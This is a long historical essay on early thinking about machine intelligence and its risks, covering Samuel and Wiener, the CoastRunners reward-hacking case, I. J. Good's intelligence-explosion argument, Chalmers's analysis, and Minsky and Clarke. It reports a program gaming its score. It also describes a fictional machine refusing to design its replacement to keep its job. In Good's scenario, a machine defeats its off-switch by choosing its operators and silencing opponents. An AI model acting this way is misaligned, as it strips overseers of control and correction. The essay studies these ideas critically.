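Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has neither magic powers nor a will. He argued that, except for an occasional malfunction, only what someone has put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

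Turing had already answered Hartree's version of the claim that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener gave much the same answer in 1964. He granted that "in one sense" the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits.

Samuel's description of subsidiary intentions fits Wiener's bottle factory exactly, so it gives no reason to think that Wiener's example could not happen, though Samuel seems not to have noticed this. The factory's owner specifies one intention, to make as many bottles as possible. Following rules that people wrote, the machine derives others from it, such as ordering more glass and running through the night, and the owner still goes bankrupt. The weak point in Samuel's description is the phrase "as specified in advance", because what people specify is often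 different from what they want.

The reply works better against the comparison with slaves. If a machine has no will, it has no wish for freedom, and people need not fear that it will resent them. Samuel was also right that the responsibility lies with the programmer, but Wiener agreed. Given the choice between believing in magic and believing that the human will is an illusion, some of Samuel's colleagues were content with the illusion. Burck reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer.

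Samuel was optimistic mostly because he believed that as machines improved, their makers would necessarily stay ahead of them in understanding, as he explained to Burck in 1964. He expected people to write programs that modify their own rules, and programs that instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. This is close to the step that leads to an intelligence explosion. It did not alarm him, because he thought no machine could do these things until someone had shown it how, and to do that people would have to understand them even better. In his view, teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than being intelligent oneself.

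Samuel's own checkers program is a poor fit for this claim. He understood its method of learning very well, but he did not have to understand checkers better than it did, which was why he found the experiment worth doing. The Perceptron went further, because it learned to recognise letters by strengthening its own connections when it got the right answer, and nobody had to write a rule for each letter. The large neural networks of 2026 also learn by adjusting their connections, on a much larger scale, and the people who train them cannot explain in detail how they reach their answers. People have built very capable machines without the kind of understanding Samuel thought they would need.

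Samuel allowed for one exception, that people might some day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain is connected. Burck added an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The arithmetic is wrong, because Burck's figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections per cell give about $10.5 billion at those prices, roughly a hundred million times less.

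### A program that pursued the score

A learning program has since done what Wiener described. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to collect points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

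Wiener had no real case like this in 1960. The researchers wanted a program that raced well, and they used the score as a stand-in for that. Samuel could still correctly say that the circling came from what people had put into the machine, since they had chosen the score as its goal, but the boat did not race as they wanted.

The boat also fits the stronger claims Wiener sometimes made. In 1964 he wrote that a machine set to play for victory would not pay "the slightest attention to any consideration except victory according to the rules". That need not be true of every learning machine. Developers now also train programs on people's judgements of the programs' behaviour, and a program trained this way can take account of things that nobody wrote into a rule. On this point Samuel's confidence in programmers looks more reasonable, at least for programmers who take the trouble to do such training.

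One video game cannot settle the rest of the dispute. It does not show how often machines go wrong in this way in ordinary work, or how much harm they would do. It also does not show whether a person could notice and step in before the harm was done, which was the other half of Wiener's argument. It does not show whether a program has a will either, but Wiener's argument about purposes did not depend on that.

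### How Wiener's view changed

Wiener had not always thought that machines themselves might be dangerous. In a passage of *Cybernetics* written in 1947, he worried that the new science would help to concentrate power, and he had only "a very slight hope" that its benefits would outweigh this danger. In a 1952 paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he said that the dangers did not come from any independent will in the machine. In a sentence that Samuel later quoted with approval, he wrote that they were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

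Wiener explained this view most fully in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A Dominican friar named Dubarle, reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, had imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would gather information about a whole population and work out the best decisions for the state. Wiener thought the real danger was that a person or group would use such machines to control everyone else, or that politicians would come to treat people as mechanically as a machine would. He was not afraid that the machine would take control by itself, because he thought it "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of the independent purpose of a human being. He called Butler's warnings incisive figures of speech and said nobody should take them too seriously.

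By 1960 Wiener was defending Butler against people who had dismissed him, and wrote that the "catastrophe" of machine domination was coming nearer. The most likely reason for the change is that he had seen a machine learn. In 1954 he thought the technique of building learning machines was "still very imperfect" and that it was too early to design a chess machine that learned. Five years later he could point to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten Samuel himself. If this is why Wiener changed his mind, Samuel's program was the main cause of the warning that Samuel then tried to refute.

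Wiener made the argument about purposes before this change. Pessimists Archive, an online newsletter about past fears of new technology, quotes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. In it he predicted that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newsletter also quotes the sentence about a nominal victory on points as if it came from this draft, but it comes from the 1960 article.

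Wiener also used the monkey's paw in the 1954 book, but only for machines that cannot learn, which he expected to be completely literal-minded. He compared machines that can learn to the djinnee, or genie, in the *Arabian Nights*, which proposes to kill the fisherman who releases it from a bottle. He wrote that a learning machine would be in no way obliged to make decisions that people would have made or would accept. For example, if a chess machine can learn and its designers have not built in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. This example is arguably closer than the monkey's paw to the boat in *CoastRunners*, where the program found a course of action that its makers had failed to rule out. By 1964 Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well.

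Wiener continued to blame people for the danger from machines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, he said there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand, and that it came from "intellectual laziness". If people became less intelligent than their machines, he said, it would be suicide, not murder. He thought machines would certainly not learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He agreed that robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine, which he nicknamed "Tin Mike". He also said people could still decide not to use a new weapon, even though they could not forget how to make it.

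Between 1954 and 1964, Wiener changed his opinion of what machines could do. In both years he thought that people would be at fault if machines came to control them. But in 1954 he expected people to lose control mainly to other people who had machines, and by 1964 he thought they could also lose it to machines that were carrying out their instructions.

Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved while the machine was working. He thought the best hope for automatic translation was a machine that offered several versions of each sentence and an expert who chose between them and taught the machine as a schoolteacher would. He recommended the same arrangement for medical diagnosis, where he expected a machine working alone to eventually cause many deaths. For nuclear weapons, he wanted machines that would work out what would happen if someone pressed the button in various circumstances, and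 above all when not to press it. But human supervision only helps if the person can keep up. A translator can take an hour over a difficult sentence, while an officer with a few minutes' warning of an attack may have to accept whatever the machine recommends. Wiener's own argument about speed therefore implies that his remedy would be weakest for nuclear weapons, the case that worried him most.

### Samuel's comments of 1981

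Samuel had not changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later P. R. Masani, who edited Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on the 1952 paper. Samuel replied in a letter of 4 March 1981 that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review because he disagreed with Wiener so much. His comments survive in several drafts. In these comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but said that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

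"Obsession" is a poor description of Wiener's concern, since he told an interviewer in 1964 that robots taking over the earth was mostly science fiction. He also never denied that computers would be useful, so the good they had done doesn't count against his warning. Samuel's stronger point was that nothing terrible had happened. But Wiener had warned about what would follow if people handed important decisions to fast learning machines, and by 1981 they had hardly begun to do so. Twenty years without disaster were evidence that Wiener had been wrong to expect that change soon, but they could not show what would happen once people made it.

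Samuel had better reason to criticise Wiener's technical forecasts. He pointed out that Wiener had expected automatic factories too early, because hardly anyone in the early 1950s realised how much even simple factory work depends on vision. Wiener had also underestimated how useful computers would be for storing and handling information. In the 1964 interview he had a "hunch" that within about a decade engineers would be using substances like those in genes as computer memory, which did not happen.

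Samuel wrote in his comments that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he believed that bulk would always severely limit computers. In 1964 Wiener still thought that a machine with the powers of a brain would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. By 1981 engineers were promising chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, and Samuel wrote that bulk was no longer so great a disadvantage. He feared that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession.

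Samuel nevertheless added to his revised draft that Wiener's 1952 conclusion, that the only danger lay in human stupidity, was "still valid". Yet Samuel himself said that one of Wiener's reasons for it had largely disappeared. Samuel's own reason, which he had given in 1960, was that a machine has no will. This does not answer the example of the bottle factory, whose owner would go bankrupt whether or not his machine had a will.

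## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959–1965

Like Arthur Samuel, I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines, but he concluded that they would leave people far behind, while Samuel thought people would stay ahead of them in understanding. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He was also one of seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, a wartime computer, according to the IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In Good's argument, the machine itself thinks of the better design, a step missing from von Neumann's argument.

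### From "modern oracle" to "explosion"

Good (1951) came close to the idea in a review of a book on computers by Douglas Hartree. Hartree kept an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves", meaning that they would handle symbols in a way that was unpredictable but useful. Good thought that if future machines could do this, existing ones presumably could too, because it was a question of finding a suitable program. A machine that was nearly human, or superhuman, could become "a modern oracle". He guessed that machines would overtake people at about the point where a machine could do its own programming. He gave no reason for this, and he did not say that the machine would keep improving, which does not follow from its being able to write itself one better program.

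The continuing process appears in a lecture that Good gave at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), was mostly about neurons and the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise patterns. Good was not very impressed with the Perceptron. He wrote that its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it, and he listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions. But he agreed with Rosenblatt that people trying to build intelligent machines might learn something from the brain, and he pointed out that an engineer might copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

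Near the end of the lecture, Good supposed that someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", for perhaps $100 million. People could then use it to design an even better one, and at this point an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

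Good did not explain how to give machines the aim of serving people, or what would count as serving people. The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have almost exactly this aim, and they make human life unbearable. A year after Good spoke, Wiener gave his Chicago lecture about purposes that leave something out.

Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, people would have only a short time to adapt between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people more time to adapt. He did not say why it would lengthen the transition, but the likely reason is that a program can do something useful, and so attract attention,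 long before anyone can build a machine as large as a brain.

### The lizard, the baby and Newton

In the 1959 version, Good says little about how hard it would be to make the first machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1962 anthology that he edited, he tried to find the hardest step. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years produced anything in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to get a machine as far as the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is handicapped by its small brain. With such a machine, people could probably build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could get to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger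 and far more economical one.

How long evolution took is weak evidence about what engineers will find difficult. Evolution also had to produce bodies that could feed themselves, heal and reproduce, and Good had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959. By 2026 programs were very good at language and mathematics, although nobody had first built a machine that could live like a lizard. Good was closer to right that a sound design could become much more intelligent mainly by getting larger. Developers have made neural networks far more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data.

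By 1965 Good thought the hardest step was building a machine as intelligent as an ape, rather than a lizard as he had thought earlier. He now considered a baby's ability to get to know objects and sounds more remarkable than anything it did later, even though animals have almost as much of this ability. In both versions of his argument, the distance from an animal to an ordinary person is greater than the distance from an ordinary person to a genius. Machine progress would therefore look slow for a long time and then sudden at the end.

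Good expected the new machines to make "giant strides every month" in medicine and other fields, and thought human scientists might have to accept a lesser role. He predicted that curing disease would cause overpopulation and that efficient robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would need to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had created. He joked that people would find them effective as long as the advice was sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". This is a peaceful takeover, in which people follow the machines' advice because it is good and looks authoritative.

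Good also considered whether a machine that feels no pleasure or pain could have motives. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might turn out to have feelings. The missile is also a counterexample to Samuel's 1960 claim that a machine is harmless because it has no will, since a missile follows its target without having one.

### The last invention

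Good gave the argument the form that people still quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual work. Since this work includes designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

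The documentary filmmaker James Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people often leave out this proviso when they quote the sentence. Good himself left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The proviso matters because it shows that he expected people to have to ask the machine how to control it. But a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already doing what people want, and people who do not know how to control it have no independent way to check the explanation. The proviso therefore assumes that someone has solved much of the problem before the machine gives its advice.

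Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He argued that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion that would follow. Good did not explain the factor of two, but he may have been thinking of the baby Newton, since a genius's brain is physically much like anyone else's.

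### Why survival was supposed to depend on it

The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good gave no direct argument for this, but he wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those the machines would create. Barrat thinks he had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which seemed too complicated for people to solve without better thinking. This is plausible, since Good later described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War". Barrat's reading would also explain the word "early", because the machine would have to arrive before the disaster it was meant to prevent.

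Good tried to estimate what the machine would be worth. C. F. Carter, a writer on economic growth, had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, which he called a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the project is worth the money if its chance of success is better than one in a billion.

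But this calculation counts only good outcomes, and Good admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Suppose a bad outcome would lose as much as a good one would gain, and the bad outcome has a 50.1% chance and the good one 49.9%. The expected loss is then 2,000 keynes, two million times the cost of building the machine. When the stakes are this large, the price hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on which outcome is more likely. Good gave no estimate of that, so his figures do not support building the machine early.

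### What the subassembly theory was for

"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) devotes only one paragraph to the intelligence explosion. Its main chapter, which is twenty pages long, is on a theory of how the network in a brain stores and recalls meanings. Good wanted such a theory because he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the human brain or human thought, and he expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network.

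Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for perhaps half a second and correspond to a single conscious thought, such as a word. Good added that each assembly contains smaller, more tightly connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When fatigue breaks up an assembly, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies, along with what the person is seeing and hearing, influence which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

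Good applied this to people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. If a brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the current digit cannot determine the next one, because a 5 is sometimes followed by a 9 and sometimes by a 3. But if traces of the last six digits are still active, together they can determine the next digit, as 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 leads to 5. As long as no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, remembering what follows each run is enough to recite all 500 digits.

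The theory also gave Good a reason to think that a machine should store meanings instead of sentences. Suppose every idea can be expressed in 100 ways. A brain that stored each sentence separately would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, connections to associate two ideas, while a brain that stored the ideas themselves would need only one. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive, so he cared about reducing the number of connections.

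Good wanted his subassembly theory to make it believable that a neural network could learn what words mean much as a child does, through reward and punishment, without programmers first having to solve every problem about meaning. He proposed that the connections between artificial neurons should become stronger or weaker with experience. He was broadly right, since the large neural networks of 2026 handle language well although nobody has written down for them what each word means. But their designers did not need the subassembly theory or the miniature radio transmitters that Good suggested for connecting the neurons.

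Good's argument for an explosion does not depend on his being right about assemblies in the brain. If he was wrong, people might take longer to build the first ultraintelligent machine or build it differently, but it could still design a better one.

### The argument in steps

Good's paragraph moves quickly. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be a better designer than any person.
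3. People designed this machine, so a better designer than people can design a more intelligent one.
4. The new machine will be a better designer still, so it can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. Each gain in intelligence produces a large enough gain in design ability to stop the gains from dwindling away.
6. Therefore the machines will become far more intelligent than the first one.

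Good stated the first two steps, left readers to infer the next two, and never mentioned the fifth. Without the fifth step, each machine could be more intelligent than the one before, as he said, but the total gain in intelligence could still be small.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified this missing step as the most crucial assumption and called it the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers saw three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better at design.

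Chalmers also divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. He argued that people will build a human-level machine, that this will soon lead to a machine more intelligent than any person, and that this second machine will soon lead to superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the cleverest person's as that person's is above a mouse's. He allowed centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, and said that "defeaters" such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision could prevent any of the three.

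A problem with Good's wording is that his first machine already far surpasses everyone by definition, so his conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind is true before the machine has designed anything. Chalmers starts the explosion from a machine only somewhat more intelligent than the cleverest person, so he has to explain how the large gap arises.

Good and Bowden disagreed about the middle stage. Chalmers argued that it depends on whether people reach human level by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning methods usually are extendible, but copying a human brain exactly may not be, because a more accurate copy is not more intelligent. Good's method would probably qualify, since he wanted to imitate the brain only loosely and vary the design. This does not justify his guess that twice the money would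 be enough.

Chalmers showed that the argument also works without a single measure of intelligence. It needs some ability, such as skill at programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. If this ability explodes, any other ability that rises with it will explode too. This version of the argument is close to Good's 1951 remark about a machine that does its own programming. It also shows why people cannot assume that everything would improve together. Chalmers thought an explosion in scientific ability was more plausible than one in happiness.

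### Two calculations

Chalmers's example of diminishing returns shows what happens when the fifth step fails. Suppose one machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. If the designer's intelligence is 1, the machines' intelligence rises to 1.10, then 1.155, then about 1.18. It is about 1.206 after five generations and levels off near 1.21, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

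If each generation instead gains 10% over the last, intelligence passes 100 times its starting value in the 49th generation. Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and for one kind of machine that people can build.

In one intermediate case, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n. Intelligence then has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Showing that intelligence has no upper limit is therefore not enough to show that it will explode.

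Suppose that human-level machines take two years to design computers that are twice as fast, and then run on those computers. They do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to four years. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with about a day and a half left before the end of the fourth year. After twenty they are about a million times as fast, with two minutes left. The calculation gives infinite speed at exactly four years. This is a finite-time infinity, a quantity that becomes infinite at a definite date.

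No real computer could do this. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits, but he thought machines might far exceed human speed before reaching them. The calculation also assumes that every part of the work speeds up, including building the new computers. If building each one always took a month, twenty doublings would take about five years and eight months, and the speed would still grow extraordinarily fast but never become infinite.

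Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate, so a rapid increase in one does not guarantee a rapid increase in the other. For example, if the shrinking gains in intelligence happened on the four-year schedule, there would be infinitely many generations by the end, but intelligence would be only 1.21 times its starting value. A machine slightly cleverer than its designer and a million times faster could be extremely powerful, but its power would come from speed.

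Good's papers do not settle which calculation is closer to the truth. In 1965 he guessed that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with 10¹³. If he was right, good design could make up for having 10,000 times fewer components, and a carelessly designed first machine would leave a better designer a lot of room for improvement. That would show that the early gains could be large, but not that they would continue. Nobody in the 1960s could measure how much design ability a gain in intelligence produces, although by 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to start trying.

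### Good's own doubts

Despite the word "unquestionably", Good doubted several parts of the argument, and he expressed most of these doubts in 1962. He thought that machines might have a ceiling. If so, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in science would then be to breed men and women of greater genius, an idea he took from an article by R. A. McConnell. Good considered it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling, but he did not say why.

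In a note to the same chapter, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organise. It might become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not more intelligent, but Good preferred other explanations. A neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and a larger head might make a person top-heavy. These are limits on bodies and would not stop someone from building a machine the size of a room. He also mentioned a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on small neural networks might be a poor guide to how large ones behave.

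An intelligence explosion might also stall if a selfish machine did not want to design its own replacement. In 1965 Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This would keep the explosion going but make the problem of control worse, because a machine that puts its own interests first is not docile, and it would now have more equipment. Growing larger might not help the machine if large brains are hard to organise.

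The anthology's associate editor raised another doubt in a comment at the end of the chapter. He suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, where people might get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. It is a poor example, because psychical research may have made no progress because there is nothing to find. But he was right that more intelligence does not always mean faster science, since some questions need experiments that take years however clever the scientist is.

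### One oracle under the United Nations

Good also worried that if there were more than one of these machines, they might come into conflict. In 1962 he wrote that there should therefore sooner or later be only one "futuristic oracle", under the control of the United Nations. He thought a single oracle was possible even if America and Russia built the first two. Machines can exchange information much faster than a human committee can talk, so closely connected machines could act as one. He imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, where they would "presumably decide to connect themselves together". He called this a possible route to world government.

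Good playfully suggested that machines serving rival governments might merge and bring peace under the United Nations, but the idea has a serious difficulty. A machine that faithfully served its own government would have no reason to merge with its rival unless both governments wanted it to. If the machines merged without permission, they would have made a momentous political decision by themselves, and it is hard to see why machines that had ignored their own governments would then obey the United Nations.

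### Good's change of mind

Barrat reported that Good later became much more pessimistic. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his longtime assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy.

In a 1998 note, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. Writing about himself in the third person, he added, "He thinks we are lemmings". In 1962 he had hoped that the machines of rival countries would make peace.

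Barrat called this a U-turn, and on the question of survival it was. But Good had already recognized the danger, mentioning extermination in 1959 and writing in 1965 that the human race might become redundant. He later changed his mind about which outcome was more likely. Pendleton remembered him as having changed his mind about the intelligence explosion itself, but Good does not retract any step of that argument in the passage Barrat quotes. The passage implies that he still expected machines powerful enough to take over, but no longer expected them to be docile.

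## The first calls to prepare, 1966–1977

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), I. J. Good still hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be good for humanity, but he wanted people to start thinking about the dangers before anyone could build one. He divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeated his view that an ultraintelligent machine was a few decades away. He proposed an association to consider the implications, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which reprints the main passages, lists no earlier proposal of this kind.

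### Why Good thought it was not too early

Good acknowledged that the machine might well not come soon. But he thought its effects, good or bad, would be so great that people should already be considering even a small chance that it would.

This is an argument from expected value, the average result of an action when each possible result is weighted by its probability. Good gave no figures, but made-up ones show how the argument works. Suppose that in 1970 there was a 1% chance of an ultraintelligent machine within twenty years, and that without preparation its arrival would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, then about 3.7 billion people. If a small association could reduce that 50% to 49%, it would save on average 1% × 1% × 3.7 billion, or 370,000 lives. If fifty people worked there for all twenty years, that would be 370 lives per person per year. If the chance of early arrival were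 a hundred times smaller, it would still be almost four lives per person per year.

The result depends just as much on how far early discussion would improve the odds, which Good did not discuss. If it would not improve them at all, the association would save nobody, however large the stakes. This was a real possibility in 1970, when nobody had a machine on which to test a safeguard. An association founded in 1985 would also have known more about computers. But if people waited, the machine might arrive first, or the work might take longer than the time left. Good's argument therefore depends on some chance that the machine will arrive early, not only on a chance that it will arrive one day.

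The argument still improves on Good's 1965 calculation of the machine's worth because it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is more likely to be good or bad. In either case, discussion could make a good outcome more likely.

Good also considered how bad a takeover would be. If people became redundant and eventually extinct, he wrote, the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but with nobody to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, this would be "only a zombie world". He gave it a utility of zero and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery and a few in pomp, because he thought their utility was negative. On this scale, the loss from extinction is the value the human future would have had, so he could call it enormous only if he thought the future could be much better than much of the past.

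The usual objection to arguments of this kind is that they prove too much. Almost any imaginable disaster has some chance of happening, and anyone can make up for a tiny chance by imagining a bigger disaster. The same reasoning would justify an association to prepare for an invasion from another star. People cannot prepare for everything, and some preparations conflict. For example, sending the aliens friendly messages conflicts with keeping quiet so that they never find us.

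The best reply is that the chance has to be based on evidence, not just on the difficulty of proving that it is zero. In 1970 there was some evidence for intelligent machines, of a kind that nobody had for an invasion from the stars. Researchers were trying to build them, and computers were improving quickly. Darrach (1970), a magazine journalist, asked researchers about a very early date that Marvin Minsky had given. Many thought it wishful and said it would take 15 years, but all agreed that the machine would come. They were much too optimistic, but their opinion was a good reason to put the chance nearer to 1% than to one in a trillion.

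This reply works best when the proposed response takes little work, as Good's did. He wanted people to discuss safeguards and did not propose stopping research. Nobody in 1970 could reliably tell a chance of one in 100 from one in 100,000. At one in 100,000, the imaginary association would save a life for about every three years of work, which is still worthwhile. A programme that took a thousand times as much work and achieved no more would need almost three thousand years of work for each life. The argument therefore justifies a first discussion much better than a large programme, which would need a better estimate of the chance.

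### Why cutting the power might not be enough

Some people had suggested a simple safeguard, which was to be ready to switch off the machine's power supply. Good replied that the machine could deal with this through the advice it gave. It could recommend whom to appoint as its operators and that they be paid well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites, English workers who had smashed textile machinery in the 1810s. If necessary, it would later have them imprisoned or executed.

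Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might not know when to turn a machine off. Good argued that they might know but not want to, or that those who wanted to might no longer be there to do it. In his story, the switch always works, and the early recommendations are ones a sensible manager might accept, since it is reasonable to pay people well for a responsible job.

Good's sequence has weak points. A rule against giving the machine any say in choosing its operators would block the first steps, but he did not consider one. Stopping the machine from influencing the public would be harder, because a machine that cannot tell anyone its conclusions is useless. But it could imprison people only if it already controlled the police and the courts, or had persuaded those who did, so the last step describes how it might use power it would already need to have. Good also gave no reason why the machine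 would want to stay switched on.

Good concluded from this story that people must pay close attention to the machines' motives, "if possible", just as they should watch politicians. If a machine can influence everyone who guards the switch, the switch protects people only as long as the machine is not trying to defeat it, so its aims become the main question. Politicians and the machine both gain power by persuading people, but voters mostly judge politicians by what they have done and then vote them out, and the machine in Good's story removes that remedy. By adding "if possible", Good admitted that he had no method for finding out what a machine's motives were.

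### Minsky and Clarke

Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, raised the question of control in *Scientific American* in September 1966. Fifty years later the magazine reprinted part of his article as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky thought that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet both conditions. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, a limit much like the one von Neumann had described for simple automata. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had written programs without this limit.

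Good had not mentioned that a machine must be able to recognise an improvement, which is difficult. In checkers, a program that wins more games has improved. General intelligence has no such clear score, and a program that used a poor one might raise its score without becoming more intelligent. If Minsky was right, self-improvement should appear first in tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as making a program run faster.

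Minsky then wrote that the presence on earth of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people do and hope for, "whether or not we could retain some sort of control", and "assuming that we would want to". The magazine's title makes this sound more like a warning than it was, because Minsky set the question of control aside to make a point about human aspirations. He was blunter four years later, if Darrach quoted him correctly: "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities."

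Minsky's remarks reached a much larger public through *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), which the novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote for the December issue of Playboy. Clarke quoted Minsky and Good at length and told readers that machines would improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction", with each generation of computers perhaps lasting only a few months. He complained that hardly any study of the social effects of computers had faced the problem Minsky raised, and he called the phrase about wanting to keep control "ominous". He thought the stupidity of existing computers gave people a false sense of security, like that of a buggy-whip maker in 1900 who feels reassured whenever he passes a broken-down car.

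Clarke also quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". He then repeated Good's sentence about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile.

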